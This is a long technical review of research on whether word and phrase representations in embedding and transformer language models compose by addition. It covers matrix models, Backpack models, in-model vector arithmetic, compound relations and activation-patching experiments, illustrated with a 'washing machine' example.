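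In their second test, a model is given a word in a sentence and has to find another sentence that uses it in the same sense. For example, "black smear campaign" belongs with "black hatred" and not with a black mood, a black sense of humour or black coffee. Kober and colleagues added the word's vector to those of up to four content words on each side, and picked the option whose sum was most similar to the original sentence's. The table gives the share of correct answers, along with a baseline that only counts the words two contexts have in common.

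| Method | Nouns, 2 options | Nouns, 5 options | Adjectives, 2 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| SENSEMBED | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Counting shared words | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Guessing | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Plain addition therefore did about as well as sense vectors, even when SENSEMBED had sense labels for the test sentences. Those labels raised SENSEMBED's score on nouns with five options only from 0.53 to 0.54.

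Kober and colleagues explain this by the AND-like behaviour of addition. Adding the vectors for "dry" and "clothes" gives less weight to the contexts that "dry" shares with "weather" or "wine". In the same way, adding "river" or "account" to "bank" emphasises the relevant meaning of "bank".

But the test mainly shows that a word tends to have the same sense in similar contexts. It doesn't show that addition changes what "black" contributes, because the vector for "black" is the same in every sum and only the other words can distinguish the options. Just counting shared words achieves much of the same performance.

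An earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh, 2011), kept the context constant and got a very different result. People rated how similar two verbs are in a given sentence. For example, "the table showed the result" is close in meaning to "the table expressed the result" but not to "the table pictured the result", whereas "the map showed the location" is close to "the map pictured the location" but not to "the map expressed the location". Similarities computed by adding the word vectors had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ratings, compared with 0.16 for the verb vectors alone. Under addition, the average similarity was 0.90 both for pairs that should be similar and for pairs that shouldn't.

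The algebra explains why. When two sentences differ only in the verb, subtracting one sum from the other leaves

v(show) − v(express)

whatever the subject and object are. The context can change the cosine a little by making both sums longer, but it can't bring "show" closer to "express" in one sentence and closer to "picture" in another. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh used older vectors based on word counts, and better ones might have raised the scores. The cancellation would remain.

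The washing machine example is closer to this second test. Knowing that a passage is about laundry doesn't help, because both readings are about laundry. Adding "machine" also does little to remove the unwanted part of "washing". Adding "clothes" to "dry" can weaken the wine sense, because texts about clothes rarely mention dry wine. But texts about washing machines constantly mention clean things, so adding "machine" would, if anything, strengthen the link to "clean".

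### Words that act on other words

Matrix models let the noun change what the adjective contributes. *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices* (Baroni and Zamparelli, 2010) uses a matrix for each adjective because even "red" works differently with different nouns. A red Ferrari is red on the outside, while a red watermelon is red on the inside.

Baroni, Bernardi and Zamparelli (2014), in *Frege in Space*, give a small example with invented numbers. Each noun has two entries, which record how often it occurs near "runs" and near "barks". "Dog" is (1, 5), and "old" is this matrix:

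| OLD | from "runs" | from "barks" |
|---|---|---|
| to "runs" | 0.5 | 0 |
| to "barks" | 0.3 | 1 |

Each row gives one entry of the result. For "old dog", they are

runs: 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 0.5

barks: 0.3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 5.3

An old dog runs half as much and barks slightly more. In the same example, which uses made-up numbers, "cat" is (4, 0) and "old cat" is (2, 1.2). "Old" lowers the first entry by 0.5 for the dog and by 2 for the cat, whereas an added vector would change both by the same amount, so the proof about linear readouts doesn't apply.

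Baroni and colleagues mention that matrices also have an advantage over addition for long phrases. "Siamese", "spayed", "short-haired" and "cat" all suggest a pet, so adding their vectors makes the "pet" entry far larger than any other. Addition overshoots in the same way when it gives a washing machine that someone has washed a cleanliness score of +3. A matrix can leave an entry unchanged if it is already high enough.

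To learn the matrices, Baroni and Zamparelli treated frequent phrases as single words and computed vectors for them from a corpus of 2.83 billion words. For each of 36 adjectives, they then used regression to find the matrix that best turned noun vectors into phrase vectors. They tested the matrices on phrases left out of the regression by ranking about 41,000 words and phrases by similarity to the predicted vector. The real phrase had a median rank of 170, compared with 257 for addition and 448 for the noun's vector alone. This is a clear improvement, but 27% of the phrases ranked outside the top 1,000.

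They also hoped that one matrix could handle several senses of an adjective. The matrix for "green" could turn the features of physical objects into colour and those of abstract things into politics, which would cover both "green chair" and "green initiative". They didn't test this directly, but the method worked best for highly ambiguous adjectives such as "new" and "great". These adjectives are also very common, though, so the method had more examples to learn from.

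Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh extended the idea to verbs. The table for "show" records which features of subjects go with which features of objects, summed over all uses of "show" in a corpus. On their test, the method reached a correlation of 0.21, the best of those they compared but far below the 0.62 agreement between people. In a fully general version with 300 numbers per noun, a verb with a subject and an object would need 27 million parameters, according to *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015), and a verb like "give", with two objects, would need 8.1 billion.

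A matrix could handle "washing machine" by leaving the noun's cleanliness unchanged and changing other features. Baroni and Zamparelli learn a separate matrix for each grammatical position, so "washing" before a noun would be represented independently of the verb "wash". In effect, this gives the word two senses, and its grammatical position determines which one is used. But they learned each adjective's matrix from at least 200 nouns, and "washing" comes before only a few, such as "machine", "line" and "powder".

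*Learning Sense-Specific Static Embeddings using Contextualised Word Embeddings as a Proxy* (2021) suggests a way around this shortage. It keeps one vector per word and multiplies it by a matrix assigned to each sense rather than to each word. A single "purpose" matrix might then work for "washing", "frying" and "sewing", if the change of meaning is regular.

### Backpack language models

Backpack models put the senses into the language model itself. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give each token in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, 16 in most of their models, and represent each position in a text as a weighted sum:

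oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here xⱼ is the token at position j, and C(xⱼ)ₗ is its l-th sense vector, which is the same in every text. A transformer uses the context to compute the nonnegative weight αₗᵢⱼ, which determines how much this vector contributes at position i. The model then predicts the next token from oᵢ with a single linear step, so one can calculate exactly what each sense vector adds to each prediction.

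This design combines the two rival accounts. Each word has a fixed, finite list of sense vectors, as the sense-specific account requires, but their weights change with context, and so does the word's contribution, as in the rewriting account. Suppose "washing" had one sense vector, 2u, for making things clean and another, q, for everything else about washing. In "she is washing the machine", the model could give both a weight of 1. In "washing machine", it could give 2u a weight of 0, so the phrase "dirty washing machine" would keep its cleanliness score of −1. Addition works here only because the transformer has already recognised the phrase and set the weights to match. Recognising the phrase is the hard part, and the formula doesn't explain how the transformer does it.

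Hewitt and colleagues found that the restriction has little effect on prediction but makes the model larger. Their biggest Backpack has 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that computes the weights. They compared it with an ordinary transformer of 124 million parameters. The two had almost the same perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on held-out web text (20.1 for the Backpack and 20.2 for the transformer). The Backpack was better at predicting the last word of passages that require a long context (37.5% accuracy against 34.9%) but worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). Using several vectors per word greatly reduced perplexity. In a smaller Backpack with a shorter training run, it was 38.6 with one vector per word and 26.0 with 16.

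Hewitt and colleagues say the learned vectors encode "predictive utility", or what a word helps predict. The vectors do not correspond to dictionary senses. Vector 3 usually encodes the next piece of text, such as "cutter" after "pizza". Vector 14 encodes typical objects of verbs, such as "bridges" and "wall" for "build". For "science", one vector is associated with "fiction" and "denial", another with "replication", and another with "settled". These reflect different things one might say about science, but the word means much the same in each case.

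The way the model sets its weights may encourage this. The weights for each numbered vector add up to 1 across all the words in the context. Giving more weight to vector 3 of "washing" therefore leaves less for vector 3 of "dirty" and "machine", but doesn't reduce the weights of the other vectors of "washing". The model has no built-in step for choosing between the senses of one word.

The vectors affect what the model writes. Vector 10 carries gender stereotypes for words such as "nurse" and "CEO". Hewitt and colleagues measured how many times more likely the model was to continue with the favored pronoun, "he" or "she", than with the other. Removing vector 10 from the profession words reduced the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, where 1 would mean no bias.

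Because the weights can't be negative, a Backpack can ignore a sense vector but can't subtract it. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) kept this restriction. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, removed it by computing two sets of weights and subtracting a multiple of one from the other. In a financial context, the model gives the river sense of "bank" a weight of −0.50. At about 70 million parameters each, the original Backpack had a perplexity of 24.60, the new version 23.52 and an ordinary transformer 21.09. Adding the two sets of weights instead of subtracting gave only 28% of the improvement, so most of it seems to come from subtraction.

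Subtracting the wrong senses helps, which suggests that the learned vectors still mix meanings that the context has to separate. If each sense had its own clean vector, ignoring the wrong ones would be enough. By contrast, Arora and colleagues' sparse coding produced mostly positive weights, even though it allowed negative ones. They suggest that the topics that are present explain a word's occurrences better than the topics that are absent. In a particular sentence, however, it can be useful to rule a meaning out.

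Subtraction helped less as the models grew, lowering perplexity by 4.4% at 70 million parameters and by 2.5% at 350 million. Even a model with 350 million parameters is tiny by current standards. The new weights also gave no advantage on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Skianis and colleagues also tried subtractive attention in an ordinary transformer, where it made almost no difference (21.00 versus 21.09). They had expected this, because an attention head's matrices can already reverse the sign of whatever the head copies.

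## Measuring whether phrases equal the sum of their parts inside language models

A transformer always works by addition in a trivial sense, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The arithmetic that turns Madrid into Paris also requires that the same vector produce the same change in different words.

Most studies take vectors out of a model and check whether some add up to another. A good match shows that a sum approximates what the model computes, but the model may compute it in a different way. To show that the model relies on the addition, a researcher has to insert a vector into a running model and see whether the output changes as predicted.

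### A vector that turns countries into capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tracked how GPT2-Medium, a small model even then, produced the name of a capital city. They gave it the capital of France as a solved example and asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they applied the model's final step, which turns a vector into a prediction of the next word, to the residual stream. This method is called the logit lens. The top prediction was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward. The MLP in layer 19 caused the switch by adding a vector to the residual stream.

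The researchers then copied this vector, which came from a question about Poland, into a meaningless string of words that kept repeating "China" and had nothing to do with capitals. Normally the model would continue the pattern. When they replaced the outputs of the last six MLP layers with the copied vector, the top prediction became "Beijing", so the vector had worked as "capital of" for China too.

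Over all the countries tested, adding the vector made the right capital the top prediction 21.3% of the time and raised its typical rank from about 10th to about 3rd. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect, and occasionally it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. A vector for capitalising a word succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense only 7.8%. Subtracting the capitalisation vector made the model write in lower case.

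This is good evidence that the model itself adds a reusable vector, although the success rates suggest that the vector is only part of how it gets the answer. The evidence is also fairly narrow. In GPT-J, a larger model, the capitalisation vector worked well but the other two had weak effects. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the mechanism for relations that are not one-to-one, such as a country's official language, which many countries may share. The mechanism also seems to be for recalling things learned in training. When the answer was already in the prompt, the models could still copy it fairly well with many of their MLP layers removed.

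If washing worked the same way, a model would have a vector that makes things clean, and it would get "dirty washing machine" right by not adding that vector. The experiment reveals little about how a model would make that choice, because the prompt about France had already established that the question was about capitals, and the researchers extracted the vector after the model had identified this. As with the weights of a Backpack model, the difficult part is determining what to add, which happens before the addition.

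### Concept and token subspaces

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, revisited the analogies of Mikolov and colleagues using vectors from inside Llama-2-7b. A language model's vector for "boat" has to represent the word's meaning, a vehicle that floats, and also that the word is English, lower-case and singular, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". Feucht and colleagues suspected that this other information interferes with adding and subtracting word meanings.

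To filter it out, they used two groups of attention heads known from their earlier work. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, while token induction heads copy the exact word. What a head does to the vector it copies amounts to multiplying it by two matrices. One, V, compresses the vector to a much smaller size, and the other, O, expands it again and writes it to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues multiplied the two matrices for each of the 80 strongest concept heads and added up the results:

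L = Σ OₕVₕ

Multiplying a vector by L, called a concept lens, keeps roughly the information that these heads would copy. A token lens is built in the same way from the token heads.

They then ran each word through the model separately, after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", and saved the vector at its last token. For the analogy between Athens and Beijing, they calculated

L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

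and counted it as correct if L·Beijing was nearer to the result than the vector of any other word in the task. With the raw vectors, this kind of arithmetic was right 47% of the time. With the concept lens it was right 80% of the time, about as often as the model itself when prompted with five solved examples.

The token lens also raised accuracy on analogies that change a word's form, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing", from about 30% to about 80%. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but plural verbs such as "searches" worked only with the token lens, possibly because verb agreement has little to do with meaning. A matrix built from all the model's heads did worse than the right lens on most tasks, so the improvement depends on choosing the heads. Feucht and colleagues could also reduce the lenses from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy, which shows that the useful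 information takes up little of the vector.

Two of the failures are relevant to collisions. In one, analogies between countries and their currencies became much less accurate when the researchers left out the opening phrases. The researchers suggest that a word like "real" is hard to recognise as a currency on its own. Here, context had to pick out the right sense before the word's representation could be used in the sum.

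The other failure was with opposites. One step would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and also from "impossible" to "possible", so that

possible − impossible = impossible − possible

This is true only if the two words have the same vector. Washing, too, is a change that no fixed shift can represent.

The study shows that sums fit well in the right part of the vector. It doesn't show that Llama-2-7b itself adds this way, because the researchers took the word vectors from separate runs and did the adding. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues speculate that the difference between the Athens and Greece vectors, after applying the concept lens, may be the same vector that Merullo and colleagues found in MLP layers. To confirm this, someone would have to insert the difference into a running model.

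Still, the result suggests that a model's representation of "dirty washing machine" could be far from the sum of its words' representations merely because of spelling or other irrelevant information.

Analogies can also succeed where a collision is present, because anything both members of a pair share cancels out. Zhang and McCoy show this for whole sentences, using several embedding models and three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). They took sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and changed only the subject or only the object. In ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, analogous changes produced similar differences between sentence vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89. Both a plain sum of words and Zhang and McCoy's formula, which multiplies each word by its role, would predict this, so a successful analogy doesn't show what the parts are.

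By the same logic, "dirty washing machine" minus "clean washing machine" could match "dirty shirt" minus "clean shirt" even if the model stored "washing machine" as a single unit. To detect this, a test would have to change the word "washing".

### Compounds like "a machine for washing"

Linguists have long studied compounds whose two words have an unstated relation. A brick house is made of brick, a country house is in the country, and a public house is for the public, just as a washing machine is for washing. The closest evidence on how models represent such relations comes from *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?* (Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux, 2024), an earlier study of BERT and similar models.

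Ormerod and colleagues used 300 compounds in groups of five, chosen so that a shared word would not indicate whether two compounds had the same relation between their words. A "mountain breeze" and a "kitchen breeze" are both named for their location, but a "storm breeze" occurs during a storm. A "mountain cabin" is also in the mountains, but a "mountain magazine" is about them. They put each compound in a minimal sentence such as "They are war riots", averaged the vectors of its two words, and tested whether compounds with the same relation had more similar vectors.

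For comparison, they put the two words in separate sentences, "It is a war" and "They are riots", and averaged the words' vectors. The average of two vectors is half their sum, so this condition directly tests additive composition.

In RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, the vectors reflected the relation between the words better when the words appeared in the same sentence. The difference was statistically significant in 9 of 12 layers, and in 5 of 6 layers of a smaller version. The effects were modest, with correlations of at most about 0.2. XLNet, another model of the period, showed no significant difference. Ormerod and colleagues suggest that it mostly relied on which relations each word tends to appear in, such as "mountain" often naming the location of something.

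A more detailed test used ratings from 34 people of how well each of 18 relations fits each of 60 compounds. A linear regression learned to predict these ratings from the vectors of 58 compounds. It was then tested on whether its predictions for the other two could be matched to the right compounds, where guessing would be right half the time. For all four models trained only on English, including XLNet, the matching was more accurate in every layer when the compound's two words had shared a sentence.

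Adding the representations of the separately processed words therefore loses part of the relation between them. This is fairly direct evidence that these models do more than add, at least for the part of the meaning that matters most in "washing machine". It doesn't identify what else they do, because a model could work out the relation from the two words or retrieve a stored meaning for a familiar compound, and either would improve the regression. The study also didn't test whether the models use the relation for anything.

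One of the five compounds that were hardest to decode was "construction equipment". People rated it as equipment for construction, but the closest predictions from the vectors were that the equipment was made of construction or derived from it, as in "steel equipment". This is similar to the washing-machine error. But the regression had only 58 compounds to learn from, and Ormerod and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the word "equipment", so the fault may lie with the regression rather than with the language models.

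Another reason for caution in applying these results to current models is that most of the models in the study, unlike most current ones, process text in both directions. Information about the relation can therefore appear at either word. In RoBERTa, the main relation was clearest at the second word, while the full set of ratings was clearest at the first.

### How close is close enough?

In newer work on compounds, addition seems to work much better. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, studied commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. They tried to predict the vectors of 8,956 compounds, such as "bookstore" and "toothache", from the vectors of each compound's two words. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.

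| Embedding model | Plain addition | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 |

Ridge regression learns one matrix for the first word and another for the second, multiplies each word's vector by its matrix, and adds the results, much like the matrix method for recording slots. It was the best of the six methods for the three commercial models, and a small neural network did no better. BERT's scores are the highest in the table but mean little, because even two random compounds often have very similar vectors in BERT. In the other models, the predictions were clearly closer to the right compound than random compounds were to each other.

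Nagar and colleagues also invented compounds, such as "zoodough", and found that addition predicted them just as well (0.862 for Mistral, against 0.854 for real compounds). They conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from their training data. This doesn't follow, because they tested only trained models, which can apply what they have learned to new words.

Real compounds include "dumbbell" and "hotdog", whose meanings are nothing like the sum of their parts, while made-up compounds such as "zoodough" have no established meaning that could differ from the sum. If both sets have the same average similarity, the measure probably isn't very sensitive to whether a compound's meaning follows from its parts. Some of the similarity may come from shared spelling.

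A similarity of 0.85 also leaves more room for error than it seems to. The part of the compound's vector that points in the direction of the sum accounts for 0.85², or about 72%, of its squared length. The sum doesn't capture the other 28%, which could easily include the relation between the words. In the invented example, cleanliness is one direction among hundreds or thousands, so a sum could get the sign of cleanliness wrong and still have a very high cosine similarity to the right vector. The findings of Nagar and Ormerod are therefore compatible, because a sum can be close to the compound and still lack the relation.

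Nagar and colleagues found that addition also works for phrases with an adjective. In the Google and Mistral models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was closer to "red ball" than the sentence "ball is red-colored" was, and nearly as close as "red-colored ball". But they deliberately chose adjectives of colour, material, size and shape, which can combine with almost any noun without much change in meaning, so the results show how well addition works when the words barely affect each other's meaning. The experiments also use only the models' final outputs, so they show that a sum approximates the result but not that the models compute one.

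In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,458 sentences, each a request, with the concepts they contained, such as a location or a film genre. They estimated one vector for each of 47 concepts, then added these vectors to predict the embedding of a combination left out of the estimation. In SBERT, a model for comparing sentences, the additive signal grew stronger through the layers but weakened at the top layer.

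Guo and colleagues name "hot dog" and sarcasm as cases that addition cannot capture. Their test would not easily detect such cases, because they first averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same concepts. If a word meant something unusual in one sentence, the average would largely hide it.

### Adjectives, probes and prompts

An adjective can change what follows from a sentence. Someone who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models answer when asked about such inferences with what a researcher can read from their activations. They used three datasets:

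- AddOne asks whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it, as in the examples of the record and the thief.
- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb has 45 handmade sets of three words, such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to choose the compound that is closer in meaning to the noun.

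The experiments covered Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2, with three versions of each: a base model, the same model after training to follow instructions, and a larger one. Scores from prompting the models on AddOne varied widely. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100.

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
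| Llama 2 | 77.97 | 18.01 | 78.49 |
| CodeLlama | 78.49 | 75.36 | 54.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.58 | 20.87 | 12.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.49 | 29.61 | 59.76 |

On PLANE, every score was between 33.33 and 42.67. On CompComb, accuracy ranged from 45% to 96%, and the larger versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 did slightly worse than guessing.

To examine the activations, Dhar and colleagues took vectors from every fifth layer. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained a linear probe to predict the right answer. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was more similar to the vector for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat". These measures were consistently above chance and differed little between versions of a model. For AddOne and PLANE, the probes usually did best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models represent the composed meaning reliably, but that their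 answers often don't reflect it.

The paper doesn't establish why the two measures diverge, and it states that its analysis can't show whether the models use the information that the probes find. The scores suggest one explanation. Three different models scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, and five scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE. A model that gives the same answer to every question gets 33.33 if half of the correct answers are "yes", and about 78.49 if its answer is right 85% of the time. Many of the models were therefore probably favouring one option rather than answering the questions. Instruction tuning may have changed which option they favoured, which would explain a fall from 78 to 18 better than a loss of linguistic ability would.

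The probes also had an advantage, because they learned from labelled examples what counts as a correct answer, whereas the models had to infer it from a prompt.

A successful probe also doesn't show that a model has combined the adjective with the noun. The word "alleged" nearly always blocks the inference, whatever noun follows, so a probe could do well by detecting the adjective alone. A sum of word vectors would be enough for that. Dhar and colleagues never compare a phrase with a sum, so their results aren't evidence for or against addition. They suggest using activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds.

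### Two-step questions

Some questions take two steps to answer. To say when the director of a film was born, one would normally identify the director first. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied whether models also find the intermediate answer first, using 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). In one task, the model has to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". In others, it has to add 100 to a number and double the result, or name the capital of the country where a landmark is located. The prompts contained ten solved examples and never named the intermediate step.

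Models often fail to combine steps that they can do separately. When Llama 3 models could do each step, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to combine them 72% of the time, and the 405-billion-parameter model failed 39%.

To see how the models reach correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, as Merullo and colleagues had done, to look for the intermediate answer in the middle layers. In nearly every example of the Spanish task, Llama 3 (3B) represented the English opposite before it reached the Spanish word. In the film task, the director almost never appeared, and the model seemed to go directly to the year. Across all tasks, 82% of examples clearly showed one pattern or the other. Both can produce correct answers, and accuracy was only weakly related to how often a task showed the intermediate step.

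The model's route depends on how well a fixed shift fits the task. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector that could be added to the input's embedding to approximate the vector the model uses to predict the answer. The better this worked, the less the model showed the intermediate step. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in Llama 3 (3B), and for 61% to 75% in four other models. The relationship is strong, but the 3B result is based on only 12 tasks, because the other six had too few successful examples. With a different method of decoding the activations, the figure fell to 30%.

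It makes sense that opposites need the longer route, since no fixed shift turns every word into its opposite, and adding a shift from English to Spanish doesn't change that. The film task is less clear. All its answers are years, which probably have similar vectors, so a shift could land close to the right vector by pointing towards years in general, without finding the right year.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used activation patching to confirm that the intermediate step can affect the answer. They copied one vector from a run in which the model was finding the German for the opposite of one word into a run in which it was finding the Spanish for the opposite of a second word. They chose the point where the opposite was most visible. The original Spanish answer became much less likely and the Spanish for the first word's opposite became more likely, so the model had used the copied opposite in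 a new calculation. The German answer also became more likely, so the vector must have carried more than the opposite. The effects were weaker in tasks that went from a product to its company and then to the company's chief executive or headquarters.

No comparable test exists for the direct route. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted the shift between the model's input and output vectors but didn't insert it into a running model to see whether it produced the answer. They found that models tend to skip the intermediate step when a sum approximates the whole task, but the models may do this without adding the fitted vector.

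If phrases work in a similar way, a model might recall the meaning of "washing machine" directly but have to work out "carrot-washing machine" from its parts. This is only a guess, because looking up two facts in a row is a different task from working out how one word changes the meaning of another.

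## Experiments on how context changes a word's representation

A model starts with the same embedding for "current" in "electric current", "ocean current" and "current account". Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, base their method on such words because they make the effect of context easy to isolate. If the vectors for two uses of "current" differ at a later layer, the difference must come from the surrounding text or the word's position in it. *ICA Lens* (2026) follows four occurrences of "bank", two financial and two at the edge of a river. Their vectors are the same before the first layer and then separate, even though the model can use only the words to the left.

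Vectors therefore change with context, as the rewriting account requires. Researchers use two kinds of intervention to investigate the harder questions of which parts of the model make the change and whether the model uses it.

Ablation means removing part of a model to see what gets worse. For example, a researcher might set an attention head's output to zero, or replace it with the head's average output over many texts. The results can be misleading. If another head can do the same job, removing one may change little even though the model normally relies on it. Removing a part can also put the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and the damage may have little to do with what the part normally does.

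The other method is activation patching, which Khandelwal and Pavlick used on two-step questions. For example, a researcher could save the vector at "bank" from a text about a river and insert it at "bank" in a text about savings. If the model then continues as though the text were about a river, the copied vector must have contained information about the river. That information came from the context, because the word is the same in both runs. But it matters a great deal where in the text the researcher inserts the vector and where they check the result, as one of the studies below illustrates.

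### Marinated lamb and friendly lamb

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used 504 pairs of sentences that place the same noun in two contexts, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" (meat) and "She liked the friendly lamb" (an animal). The pairs covered 84 nouns, and people had rated how related the noun's meanings were in each pair. Rivière and Trott studied Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. For each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors and calculated how much of the variation in the ratings these distances explained.

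The share was 0.15 for the smallest model, 0.524 for the model with 410 million parameters and 0.598 for the best model, which has 6.9 billion. The comparable figure for agreement between people was 0.64.

The original dataset had another 168 pairs with ambiguous verbs, as in "broke the promise". Rivière and Trott left these out because Pythia processes text from left to right, so the vector at "broke" can't reflect the word "promise". In "washing machine", "washing" also comes before the word that determines its meaning. Their experiment is still relevant because it shows how a noun's vector incorporates information from the word before it.

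But a word's vector can take in information from the context without any change in what the word itself contributes. If the vector at "lamb" were just the sum of the vectors for the modifier and the noun, "marinated lamb" would still be closer to "roast lamb" than to "friendly lamb", because "marinated" is closer to "roast" than to "friendly". Additive composition could therefore also explain some of the variation in the ratings. Rivière and Trott don't report how much, so their scores show that context affects the noun's vector, but not that the model does more than add the modifier's vector to it.

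To find out how context reaches the noun's representation, they looked for attention heads that attend from the noun to the modifier. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest such head gave the modifier 76% of its attention on average. This attention rose sharply early in training, at about the time the distances began to match the human ratings.

In these sentences the modifier always comes directly before the noun, so the head might just attend to the previous word. To test this, the researchers inserted a few words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head then attended mostly to "of". Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly", but it didn't attend to the clue when it was a verb, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case". In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads attended to the clue in both kinds of sentence, so larger models may have heads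 that link words to their context more generally.

Rivière and Trott then ablated the heads by replacing the weights that determine where each head attends, using either zeros or the weights from the first step of training. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

In the 14-million-parameter model, using zeros reduced the score by about 0.03 more than ablating the comparison heads did, and using the early weights reduced it by about 0.05 more. These are large differences for a model that scores only 0.15. In the 410-million-parameter model, the difference averaged about 0.001 across all layers, and there was none in the layer that best matched human ratings. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model has other heads that can do the same job, since it has 384 heads and the smaller one has 24. This is plausible, but it means the experiment identifies heads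 that matter only in a model far smaller than any in practical use.

The heads may also be part of a general mechanism for connecting modifiers with nouns, whether or not the noun is ambiguous. A model would need this for "dirty shirt" as much as for "dirty washing machine". Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads do the same for "marinated pork", where the noun has only one relevant meaning, but another of their results suggests that they might. As the small models learned to separate the meanings of nouns, they also learned to prefer "wooden beam" to "beam wooden", and progress on one predicted progress on the other.

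Even the location of the heads seems to be partly due to chance. The researchers repeated the analysis on nine versions of the smallest model, each with different random starting weights. All nine developed in much the same way, but the head that attended most to the modifier was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the others.

### Distance between senses and the model's predictions

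Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three models from different developers: GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). Some words were homonyms, such as "bank", and others, such as "mouse" and "cloud", had acquired a newer, related meaning. The results were much the same for both groups.

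The table gives the cosine distance between a homonym's vectors in two sentences, as a mean for GPT-2 and a median for the others.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, although in Qwen the distance rose again at the last layer. But the predictions that Scott and colleagues read off with the logit lens kept diverging. For homonyms in GPT-2, the average divergence between the two predicted distributions was 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late layers.

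These findings are compatible because a small part of a vector can decide the prediction. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02, but a readout that uses just the second number gives opposite answers. A late-layer vector also has to represent what comes next, which may have little to do with the current word's meaning. Researchers who compare only the final-layer vectors for "washing" or "machine" could therefore miss a distinction that the model makes. Marques and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and measure every layer.

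However, some of the sentences make the distances hard to interpret. In the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the sentences are identical up to "pen". All three models read from left to right, so the vectors at "pen" must be identical in every layer. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so the vector at "bank" cannot reflect "river". The averages combine sentences like these with others that put the clue first, such as "The grizzly bear" and "She couldn't bear".

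To check that the distances reflect meaning, Scott and colleagues also measured how far apart the vectors for "cat" are in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the distances for such pairs were 0.11 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle ones and 0.19 in the late ones. These are much lower than the distances for homonyms, which rules out word order as the main explanation. But the two cat sentences contain the same words, while the homonym sentences mostly contain different ones, so a fairer comparison would put an unambiguous word in two unrelated sentences. The distances for "cat" and similar words also peak in the middle layers, so the peak isn't specific to ambiguous words.

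### What the swapped vectors show

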